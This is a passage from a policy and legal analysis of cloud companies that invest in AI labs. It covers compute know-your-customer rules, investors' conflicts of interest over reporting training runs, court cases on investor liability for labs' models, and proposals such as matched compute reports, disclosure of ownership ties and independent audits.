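Some chips have a protected area that could let a lab prove a fact, such as which dataset it used, without showing the cloud company anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered these techniques promising but not yet proven in commercial use.

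### Rules for foreign customers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) came closest to putting these ideas into federal law. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. They would also have had to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer's transaction that they knew could result in training a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Each report would have included the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the chip type and the lab's security practices.

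One of the drafters' examples is a US company that buys shares in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for using its computers. The US company has to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.

If Microsoft had paid for a stake in Mistral partly with Azure credits and expected Mistral to train a model of that kind, it would have had to report the training. Amazon would have had nothing to report under the same deal with Anthropic, a US company, because the reports on training covered only foreign persons. The proposal also exempted accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all US persons.

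Even for foreign labs, the proposal gave the government little power to stop a run. The government could restrict accounts linked to malicious hacking, but cloud companies would not have had to act until 180 days after the decision, by which time a 100-day run would have finished. Heim and colleagues also noted that the government had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

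*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the proposal could undermine foreign customers' trust in US cloud companies and that the government had published too little evidence for it. The objection applies mainly to the identity checks, which would have covered foreign customers of every size, because very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model. The department has not finalised the proposal. The proposed reports on training relied on Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked.

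California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered American labs. The operator of a large computing cluster would have had to identify any customer whose order was big enough to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. The bill's speed threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, the same as in the federal reporting proposal, so the invented lab's 20,000 chips would again have been too few to reach it on their own. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty.

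Federal policy since then has mainly concerned China. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but in July 2026 they still did not generally stop those companies from renting the same chips in other countries, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. One exception, described in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, is guidance from May 2025 under which an exporter may need a licence if it knows that a model trained on its chips could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another country under an arms embargo.

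Newer measures deal with renting directly. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, regulate foreign persons' remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it was awaiting a Senate vote in July. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

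On 16 November, without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) linked the rule to suspicions about Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Slashdot's *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips* (2026) calls it an interim rule. Cloud companies might challenge it in court by arguing that the bureau lacks the authority to impose it, since Freshfields described the pending bill as extending the bureau's authority.

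| Measure | Would a cloud company have to check on a US lab? | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department's KYC proposal (2024) | No, beyond confirming that it is American | Not finalised |
| California's SB 1047 | Yes | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Export guidance (2025) | Only if it knows of certain military or weapons uses abroad | Issued |
| Remote Access Security Act | No | Passed the House |
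| Cloud Security Act | No; reporting would be voluntary | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Rule on remote access (2026) | No | Announced in November 2026 |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore rent chips to Anthropic or OpenAI without asking what a training run is for. Of the arrangements described earlier, the November rule would be most likely to affect Alibaba's deal with Moonshot, if Moonshot used its credits to rent American chips outside China.

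### The price of saying no

Suppose a KYC rule did cover American labs, and a cloud company became worried about one of them. The company owns 12% of the lab, which is valued at $965 billion, and the lab has promised to spend $110 billion with the company over ten years. These figures resemble Amazon's position in Anthropic before the listing. The stake is worth $115.8 billion, and the contract would add $33 billion in profit if the company keeps 30% of the lab's payments.

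The table shows what different responses might cost. The falls in the lab's value are guesses.

| Response | Cloud revenue at risk | Assumed fall in the lab's value | Loss on the 12% stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay a $120m run by a month | Little or none | 1% | $1.2bn |
| Refuse the run | Up to $120m | 5% | $5.8bn |
| Stop serving the lab | Up to $110bn over ten years | 30% | $34.7bn |

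A supplier without shares in the customer would lose at most $120 million in revenue by refusing the run, and less if it resells the chips. The investor could lose almost 50 times that maximum on its shares.

News that the lab's own investor considered a run too dangerous could cause a 5% fall in the lab's share price, particularly now that Anthropic's shares trade every day. The lost computing alone would hardly affect the price, since a large lab spends billions of dollars a year on research computing.

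Fines could counter the incentive not to report. Under the 2024 proposal, the maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For a $120 million run, that is $240 million, or about 0.2% of the stake. If the investor expected a report to reduce the lab's value by more than 0.2%, it would lose less by paying the fine than by reporting, even if it was certain to be caught. If the transaction was the whole $110 billion contract, the maximum would be $220 billion, which no investor would risk. The individuals responsible for wilful violations could also have faced up to 20 years in prison, which might matter more to them than the share price.

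Banking history suggests that enforcement matters even when penalties are small. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### More to know, and more to lose

An investor may still be a better judge of a lab than an ordinary supplier. Its contracts can give it access to the lab's technology, and its engineers sometimes work inside the lab, so it may know what a model is for, which the meters can't show. Under the 2024 proposal, the duty to report depended on what the cloud company knew. The proposal borrowed its definition of knowledge from export law, which includes being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts, so an investor with engineers on the project would have found it hard to plead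 ignorance.

The investor also has more to lose from a disaster. If a model caused so much harm that the lab collapsed, the investor would lose its $115.8 billion stake and $33 billion of future profit, while the supplier would lose only the profit.

Whether this makes the investor more careful depends on what a report would cost it. Suppose a report would certainly prevent the disaster, but would also cancel the $120 million run and cut the lab's value by 1%. Reporting would cost the investor about $1.2 billion and save it $148.8 billion if the disaster would otherwise have happened, so it pays only if the risk of disaster is above about 0.8%. For the supplier, reporting would cost $36 million in profit and could save $33 billion, so it pays once the risk is above about 0.1%.

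So at a risk of 0.5%, the supplier would report and the investor would stay silent. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage to other people, the expected harm to them is $5 billion, but neither company counts that harm unless a court might make the company pay for it.

The investor would be more willing to report the lab if reports were routine. If a confidential report reduced the lab's value by only 0.1%, the investor would report once the risk reached about 0.1%. A rule requiring providers to report every run above a certain size would create little conflict of interest, because a report would not imply that anything was wrong. The conflict is much worse when the investor has to decide for itself whether a customer is suspicious.

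There is little evidence on how investors behave. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without review by its joint safety board with OpenAI, which suggests that an investor with a lot to lose isn't always cautious. Cloud companies have cut off customers over how they used the service, as with Parler and the Israeli defence unit, but the amounts at stake were tiny compared with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

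### Banks and auditors

Banking law allows a bank to do business with a company it is tied to, but limits how much. Under section 23A of the US Federal Reserve Act, a bank's loans to any one affiliate, plus certain other dealings with it, can't exceed 10% of the bank's capital, and the limit for all affiliates together is 20%. Loans also need collateral. Section 23B requires terms at least as good for the bank as it would get from an unrelated company. The affiliate must still pass the usual identity checks, and government examiners can inspect the bank's files.

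Most cloud investors would fall outside even these limits. A company is generally a bank's affiliate if the same owner controls both. Control normally means holding 25% of a class of voting shares, having the power to elect most directors, or having a controlling influence. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic have no ordinary votes. For some investments by banking groups, the law also presumes control at 15% of a company's equity, voting or not. Amazon has 14.6% and Google can't hold more than 14.99%, so both are just below that threshold. Amazon would be well above it if its convertible notes counted.

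Audit rules are much stricter. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, an accounting firm is not independent if it has any direct investment in the company it audits, even a single share. The rules also forbid most direct business relationships between the firm and its client, apart from the firm's professional services and ordinary purchases from the client. By this standard, Amazon could not vet Anthropic, and neither could any other large supplier. SpaceXAI, for example, has no disclosed stake in Anthropic, but its contract with the company, worth billions of dollars, would rule it out.

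Auditors who own no shares in a client still depend on it for fees, so they won't necessarily be tough on it. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after concealing huge debts. A cloud supplier that owned no shares in a customer but had a $110 billion contract with it would have a far larger financial reason to keep it happy.

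A cloud company's role resembles a bank's or an auditor's, depending on what the rule requires it to do. Reporting chip-hours and ownership details is much like a bank's record-keeping, because a regulator can inspect the originals and punish errors. Judging whether a lab described its run honestly, or whether the run is safe enough to continue, is more like an audit, because the public would be relying on the company's opinion. A company that has invested in the lab is much less credible in this role than in record-keeping.

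### When the cloud company is also a rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train their own models, so a strict KYC rule could give them useful information about a competitor. The cloud company would have learned from the reports in the 2024 proposal when a lab planned to start a large run, how big it would be and when it should finish. The proposal would have kept customers' identity records from employees who didn't need to see them, but that may not reassure a lab whose investor already receives much of its technical information.

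A cloud company that competes with its customer might also be too strict. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic but all of its Gemini models. If a delay to Claude shifted $10 billion of value from Anthropic to Google, Google would gain $10 billion and lose about $1.3 billion on its Anthropic shares. It could present the delay as a safety precaution, and Anthropic would struggle to prove otherwise. SpaceXAI, another rival, would have even more reason to be strict because it has no disclosed stake in Anthropic to protect.

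A cloud company with weak models of its own probably cares more about the investment, so it would tend to vet the customer leniently. A regulator therefore can't assume that every cloud investor will err in the same direction.

### When the lab can go elsewhere

If one cloud company refuses to host a training run, the lab can take it to another. Anthropic already uses several, so a refusal by Amazon might delay a run without preventing it. Amazon would annoy a customer and give business to a competitor, with little benefit to public safety. If no law required the refusal, Amazon might also be in breach of contract.

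A lab could also split a run between clouds, as in the previous section's example, to keep each provider below the threshold. Bank customers split cash deposits in the same way to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, until Congress made that a crime. Heim and colleagues suggest monitoring the speed of computing as well as the total. They estimate that 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips need about 90 days to perform 10^26 operations. If a lab rented that many chips for 45 days from each of two cloud companies, each company would supply only half the total, but both could tell that the lab was computing fast enough to reach the threshold in about 90 days.

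The cloud companies would have to compare records to add up the two halves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends a platform for sharing these records, and twice-yearly reports to BIS or accredited auditors on how much computing each customer uses. Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so the government would have to publish guidance on what sharing is allowed.

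Twice-yearly reports would also be slow. If one cloud company refused a 100-day run in mid-January and another accepted it the next day, the run would finish in late April, about two months before a report due at the end of June.

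## Who answers in court for a model trained on an investor's computers?

Usually only the lab answers in court. Several claimants have tried to hold a cloud investor liable for how a lab trained a model, but no court is publicly known to have done so. The copyright cases against Microsoft and OpenAI in New York are still undecided. Elon Musk's claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose failed because he sued too late. Google settled a case about a chatbot company that used its cloud.

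Owning shares in a company doesn't normally make an investor answer for what the company does. To hold a cloud investor responsible for a lab's model, a claimant has to use one of these routes:

| Route | What the claimant must prove | What matters most in a compute deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct participation | The investor itself did something unlawful | Whether its staff supplied data, ran jobs or approved a release |
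| Contributory liability (copyright) | The investor intended the lab to use its service for infringement | What the machines can do besides infringe, and what the investor encouraged |
| Vicarious liability (copyright) | The investor could supervise the infringement and had a direct financial interest in it | Rights to stop or change a run, and revenue shares |
| Aiding and abetting | The investor knew of the lab's wrongdoing and gave substantial help | What the investor knew when it delivered the money or chips |
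| Product liability | The product was defective, and the investor made it, sold it or built part of it | Whether the investor sells the model or supplied technology inside it |
| Setting aside the lab's separate legal personality | The investor dominated the lab and abused its separate status | Votes, mixed finances, and whether the lab could pay its debts |

Contributory, vicarious and aiding-and-abetting claims succeed only if someone else, here the lab, has done something wrong. In the New York cases, whether the lab did wrong depends largely on *fair use*, the rule that lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes. Microsoft argues that training a language model on books is always fair use. If Judge Sidney Stein agrees, Microsoft could defeat the claims about training without arguing over how much control it had.

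One factor in fair use is harm to the market for the original work. On 23 November Microsoft told the court that print sales of 125 of the authors' books had declined more slowly after ChatGPT and Copilot launched than before, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). At the time, the lawyers were finishing their written arguments on fair use.

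### The supercomputer

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The newspaper accused Microsoft of contributing to OpenAI's infringement and pointed to the "bespoke" supercomputing system that Microsoft had built for OpenAI. Microsoft doesn't deny its part in the training. Its *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) says that OpenAI lacked the computing power to build ever more complex models, and that Microsoft supplied both the capital and the machines.

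When the Times sued, New York's federal courts could hold a company liable for someone else's infringement if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Judge Stein applied that standard in the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025) and let the Times's claim go ahead.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court abolished that form of liability in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox is an internet provider whose subscribers had copied music illegally, and a jury had ordered it to pay the record companies $1 billion. The Court held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". To show this intent, a claimant must prove either that the provider *induced* the infringement by actively encouraging it, or that its service was *tailored* to infringement, meaning it had no substantial lawful use.

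In June the Times asked to add both theories to its case. The New York Times' *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) says documents from the case support them, but the public version withholds nearly all the details. Judge Stein refused on 6 August, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports. The Times could have used both theories from the start, and adding them so late would have meant gathering new evidence about Microsoft's intentions. The Times then dropped its contributory claim against Microsoft, and the judge never decided whether Microsoft had encouraged OpenAI to infringe.

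A group of authors suing in the same court kept their claim. They argue that a supercomputer designed specifically to train OpenAI's models is a tailored service. Microsoft (2026) replies that it tailored the machine to training, not to infringement, and that the authors themselves say in their complaint that OpenAI could have trained on licensed or out-of-copyright books, which the same machine would have handled equally well.

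Microsoft has the better argument. Almost any cluster can train a model on lawful data, even one designed closely around a single lab's needs. After *Cox*, an investor should not be liable for contributory infringement just for financing a lab and building its computers, even if the investor knows what is in the training data.

The Times's rejected amendment had a more promising target: services whose "principal object", the Times said, was to download copyrighted works. A tool for collecting articles is more directly involved in the infringement than a computer is, although search engines also collect articles, and do so lawfully. In *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026), Jones Day expects claimants in AI cases to stress that AI companies do more than passively provide a connection.

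The location of the computers can also affect where a claimant sues. The plaintiffs in *Sullivan et al v OpenAI* (2026) allege that Microsoft assisted OpenAI's infringement from Azure data centres in New York, and they give this as one reason for suing there.

### Data from the investor

A company that makes or distributes unlawful copies is directly liable, whoever else is involved. But a company doesn't make a copy just by owning the computer that holds it. In 2008 the federal appeals court for New York held that when a Cablevision customer pressed the record button to save a television programme on machines at the company's premises, the customer made the copy. On that reasoning, when the invented lab's engineers start a job that copies a dataset across 20,000 rented chips, the lab makes the copies.

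The claimants in New York have therefore looked for acts by Microsoft's own staff. A group of news publishers alleges that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of its Bing search index between 2019 and 2022, in a project code-named Taxi. They also allege that Microsoft then built and ran a web crawler for OpenAI, called Project Mango, and told staff to keep it secret. The public version of their brief withholds what OpenAI paid and how many pages the crawler collected, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026).

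PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes a similar claim by authors, who argue that Microsoft is directly liable for passing copies of their books to OpenAI. Microsoft says it played no part in OpenAI's downloads from pirate libraries and argues that using the Bing index doesn't make training any less fair.

If the claimants win on this point, Microsoft will be liable for supplying data, and would be even if it owned no shares in OpenAI. A cloud company that gave a lab training data from its own products might face the same claim, but one that supplied only chips would not.

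ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in October 2025 over its cloud contract with OpenAI. Their complaint, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), blames the contract's restraint on OpenAI for inflated ChatGPT prices. Because the subscribers were challenging Microsoft's own contract, they didn't need to connect Microsoft to any wrongdoing by OpenAI. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

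### The right to stop a run

Vicarious liability doesn't require the investor to know about the infringement or intend it. *Cox* didn't change this, because the Supreme Court reviewed only contributory liability. Vicarious liability may now be the authors' best argument for holding Microsoft responsible for OpenAI's own copying.

The New York appeals court applied the doctrine in 1963 to a chain of department stores. A separate company ran the stores' record counters and sold bootleg records there. The stores took 10% or 12% of the sales and could dismiss the counter staff, so the court held the chain liable. Courts generally do not hold a landlord liable if it charges a fixed rent and has no say in the tenant's business.

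A cloud company that rents out chips at a fixed price looks more like the landlord, but Microsoft also takes a share of OpenAI's revenue, which makes it more like the department stores. It's less clear that Microsoft could supervise which books OpenAI trained on.

The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on earlier rulings that the ability to block someone's access is evidence of a right to supervise. Every cloud company can block a customer's access. If that alone proved a right to supervise, they would all meet half the test for every customer, and only the financial interest would separate investors from ordinary suppliers.

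That interest has to be direct. Banner Witcoff explains that a lower court in *Cox* rejected vicarious liability because Cox did not receive a direct financial benefit from its subscribers' infringements. The New York Times alleges in its *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that using models trained on Times articles helped add a trillion dollars to Microsoft's market value in a year, but such a gain is hard to trace to particular articles. A revenue share is easier to trace to the model, though still not to one book.

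The authors also rely on three agreements that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The public version of their brief leaves out the terms they say gave Microsoft control, but Microsoft's defence revealed that it gained a contractual right to demand retraining. PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026) reports Microsoft's argument that OpenAI used pirated books only for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, before Microsoft had that right.

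A right to make a lab retrain a model gives an investor more control over training than any power described in the CMA's published findings, though it may apply only in narrow circumstances. If an investor had this right while the lab was training on pirated books, a judge could treat it as strong evidence that the investor could supervise the training.

The dates also help Microsoft. According to the authors, OpenAI first downloaded books from the pirate site LibGen in October and November 2018, and Microsoft did not invest until June 2019, so it could hardly have supervised those downloads. OpenAI returned to LibGen after the investment, and this defence doesn't cover the later downloads.

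### Knowing help

Aiding and abetting applies to many kinds of wrongdoing besides copyright infringement. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter, Google and Facebook liable for a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it had used their platforms like anyone else. It looked for conscious and culpable participation. In *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor considered aiding and abetting separately from the majority's two theories, but agreed with the result because Sony could not prove the required intent, according to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026). Crowell's *Supreme Court Rejects Mere Knowledge Standard for Contributory Copyright Infringement* notes that indifference is not enough.

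Trading compute for equity is much less routine than providing a social media account. The investor negotiates with one lab, may build machines for it, and often learns its plans. But a claimant must still show that the investor knew about the particular wrong it helped with.

In his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Elon Musk claimed that OpenAI and two of its co-founders had breached a charitable trust by turning a non-profit project into a profitable business. He claimed that Microsoft had aided the breach by investing $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, the Miami Herald reported. He asked for $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

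On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury therefore never reached the question about Microsoft. The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, and neither judge nor jury decided whether paying for a lab's work can amount to substantial assistance.

A Florida court came closer to answering that question in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI, which she filed after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Google had supplied cloud computing to Character.AI, whose founders had earlier worked on chatbots at Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed product liability and aiding-and-abetting claims against Google to proceed, and treated the cloud infrastructure as part of the alleged assistance.

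Garcia's case against Google also rested on what Google allegedly knew about the technology from its own research. A supplier with no such knowledge would be harder to sue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

### Approving a release

Under product liability law in most US states, anyone in the business of making or selling a product can be liable for injuries caused by its defects, even if they were careful. A company that supplies a sound component is generally liable only if it took a substantial part in building it into the product. Computing used for training is even further removed, since it is used to make the product but isn't a component of it. Similarly, an oven manufacturer isn't normally liable for a baker's bad bread. Courts also disagree about whether a chatbot is a product.

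A claimant injured by a lab's model will usually need to show that the investor did more than supply machines. The estate of Suzanne Adams makes that claim against Microsoft. Adams's son killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and her estate sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. It was the first case against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, according to the complaint cited in Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

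Fortune (2025) reports that the estate alleges Microsoft approved a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated". Microsoft plausibly had a say, because it and OpenAI had a joint board to review releases. The estate would still have to show that Microsoft reviewed this version, knew about the shortened tests, and could have prevented or delayed the release. Microsoft would then be answering for its own decision, and it would hardly matter whose computers had trained the model.

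The estate also sued 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. The defendants in a related federal suit include ten unnamed investors but not Microsoft. Judge William Orrick has refused to dismiss at least part of that case, according to *Lyons v. Open AI Foundation* by Hagens Berman, the plaintiffs' law firm. Suing unnamed defendants lets claimants add names later if they find evidence against particular investors. Other claimants don't sue investors. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, blames ChatGPT's design for nearly killing a 34-year-old Californian, and its only defendants are three OpenAI entities and Altman.

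### Selling the model

An investor faces separate risks once it sells the lab's model through its own service. The news publishers are currently pressing two kinds of claims against Microsoft alone, while they ask the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct in the case. One kind concerns what the models produce, and the other concerns *grounding*, in which a chatbot retrieves articles to help it answer a question. Microsoft can't defend against these claims by saying that OpenAI directed the training, since Microsoft runs Copilot itself.

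In its defence, Microsoft told the court that Copilot rarely copies books and had reproduced passages 24 times in 8.2 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*. That is about once in 340,000 conversations. The authors' expert found 437 verbatim reproductions from 43 of 212 books. A determined person can therefore obtain copied text, though Microsoft's figure suggests that ordinary users seldom receive it.

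Two days before making that argument, Microsoft began selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through Foundry, its service for business customers. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. Suppose a customer used it to break into a hospital's network. The hospital could ask whether Microsoft had checked the customer, monitored the account or ignored warnings. Microsoft might have good answers, but they would concern how it ran Foundry. Amazon and Google could face the same questions about selling Claude, even if Anthropic had trained it entirely on another company's computers.

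### Who ends up paying?

When a company loses in court, another company may have to pay under an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. AI companies offer indemnities to customers. Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot services against copyright claims, subject to conditions, and OpenAI made a similar promise in 2023, as Proskauer describes.

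Cloud contracts often require the lab to indemnify the cloud company. AWS's standard agreement, for example, makes customers indemnify Amazon against third parties' claims over the customers' use of its services. A large lab can negotiate different terms, and how Microsoft and OpenAI would split a copyright judgment doesn't appear to be public.

An indemnity from a lab is worth less to a supplier that owns shares in the lab than to one that doesn't. If a court ordered Microsoft to pay $1 billion and OpenAI reimbursed it in full, OpenAI would be worth about $1 billion less. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so its stake would still lose roughly $250 million in value. The indemnity is also worthless if the lab runs out of money.

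Insurance doesn't remove that risk. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Amazon and Google weren't defendants, but they bore part of the cost as shareholders.

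A lab financed with credits may be unable to pay damages. Suppose the invented lab has $880 million of credits left, $5 million in cash, and a court order to pay an injured person $200 million. Unless its cloud contract lets it sell the credits, it can pay only a fortieth of the damages, even though it has enough credits for seven more training runs at $120 million each.

The injured person might ask a court to disregard the lab's separate legal personality and make the cloud company pay. Judges in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, do this only in exceptional cases. They look for an owner that ran the company as part of itself and used the separation to commit a fraud or a similar injustice. If the owner gave the company too little money for the risks it took, that helps the claimant but is rarely enough alone. The hypothetical cloud company has no votes, so the claimant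 would struggle to show that it dominated the lab. A claim against Amazon over Anthropic would face the same problem.

### Should liability follow the money and the machines?

One argument for making cloud investors liable is that injured people would be more likely to collect damages. This matters most when the lab is young and has cloud credits but little cash. It matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic, which could pay most judgments themselves, though perhaps not the cost of a catastrophe.

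The other argument for liability is that it would make a cloud investor somewhat more careful, provided the investor knew about the danger and could do something about it. In the earlier example, a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage to other people, and the investor would report the lab only if the risk was above about 0.8%. If the investor also expected to pay a tenth of that damage, it would report the lab once the risk reached about 0.5%.

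Many suppliers and investors don't know how a model is being trained and can't change it. Microsoft's November purchase gave it 0.09% of Anthropic, in shares without ordinary votes. A cloud company normally can't see a customer's code or data. If Anthropic trained one model on four companies' chips, a rule that made companies liable for models trained on their chips would make all four answer for a dataset that none of them had chosen or seen. They would probably charge every lab more to cover the risk, and labs with no record of safety problems would subsidize the others.

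Current law mostly looks at what the investor did. An investor that supplied the data, approved a release or sold the model has a weak claim to be an ordinary supplier. Owning the chips or the shares shows that a company had power or stood to gain, but not that it took part in the wrongdoing.

Vicarious liability fits this pattern less well, because a right to intervene can count against an investor that never used it. The authors argue that a company able to block wrongdoing must use that power "to its fullest extent". A lawyer might therefore advise a cloud investor to give up any right to demand retraining. The investor would be safer in court but would lose a way to make the lab fix a dangerous model.

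## How could rules take account of these deals?

Regulators could learn most of what they now miss about these deals from records the companies already keep. Finding someone with no financial stake to check those records is harder. Five changes could help: matching reports from labs and cloud companies, disclosure of ownership ties, independent checks, rules that apply to whole companies, and a named officer who can stop a run.

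One hypothetical case can test all of these rules. A lab has sold 12% of its shares to cloud company A and 14% to cloud company B, all without voting rights. It trains a model on the clouds of A, B and a third company, C, which owns no part of the lab.

| Cloud company | Stake in the lab | Chip-hours supplied | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12% | 35 million | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
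| B | 14% | 28 million | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| C | None | 21 million | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total | 26% | 84 million | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

The chips and their efficiency are the same as in the earlier examples. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $168 million. The lab spends $3 billion a year on research and development.

### Two reports on the same run

A safety regulator could have the lab report the run's training compute and each cloud company report the compute it supplied, then compare the figures. The 2024 federal proposal would have collected reports from both labs and cloud companies. For export controls, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives cloud companies a formula for calculating the compute a customer used. The formula multiplies each chip's top speed by the share of that speed achieved, the seconds of use and the number of chips. The company then checks each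 customer's total against the hours it billed.

Income tax works in a similar way. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 6% of income such as interest and dividends, which banks and companies also report, and 55% of income that hardly anyone else reports.

Suppose the lab says its run took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold. The three cloud companies report 84 million chip-hours between them, so the lab's figure can be right only if the chips ran at about 30% of their top speed. The regulator could ask for the logs to check this. Today it would have no reason to ask. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the compute labs report.

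Both sides would have to count the same things. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes a "distillation loophole" in the method recommended by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A developer can train a model on a larger model's outputs without counting the compute used to train the larger one. If the lab trained a large model on A's and B's clouds and used its outputs to train a smaller one on C's, only 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be counted for the smaller model.

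The regulator would also need to know which hours belonged to which model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that data-centre operators keep a registry of the workloads they run, but the operator would usually have to rely on the lab's description of each workload. A and B have a financial reason not to question a false label. C has less reason to accept one, but its records cover only a quarter of the run.

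The simplest way for a lab to avoid such rules is to rent through a reseller, which keeps the lab's name out of A's records. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, wants AI resellers and business customers along the whole chain to disclose who owns them. Its concern is export controls, but the same requirement would help here.

### Telling the regulator about the ties

New York's disclosure statement would name A and B while the lab is private, but neither once it is publicly traded. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put the same cutoffs, 5% and 50%, into federal law. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Trahan, one of its sponsors, released an updated version in November, according to Hashim and colleagues, so some of the July terms may have changed.

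New York could fix this without a new law. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lets the state office decide what else the statement must contain and requires the lab to renew it after any material change. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already asks banks and insurers who controls them.

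The form should cover rights as well as percentages. A good model is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Under a 2018 law, it can review some foreign investments that fall well short of control if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about critical technology. The committee keeps what it receives confidential. A safety regulator could ask American cloud investors about the same rights, and also about vetoes, unpaid instalments, purchase commitments and the right to suspend service.

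In the test case, the regulator might learn that A can suspend the lab over a security risk and that B still owes the lab $2 billion, payable when new capacity opens. The regulator would then know, before the run started, who could interrupt it. But it would still miss pressure that isn't written into any contract. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found much of its evidence on Microsoft and OpenAI in internal documents, which a disclosure form would not cover.

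A could also exchange its shares for convertible notes and say that it owns nothing, or B could put a veto in a side letter. The form should therefore cover anything that gains value when the lab does, and any right to delay, stop or inspect its work, whatever document it is in. The fines would have to be larger too. New York's is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and the federal bill's is ten times that, but both are small for a lab that spends $3 billion.

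### A checker without a stake

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. The bill as it stood before the governor signed it, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in 2028. It forbids a lab to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same wording.

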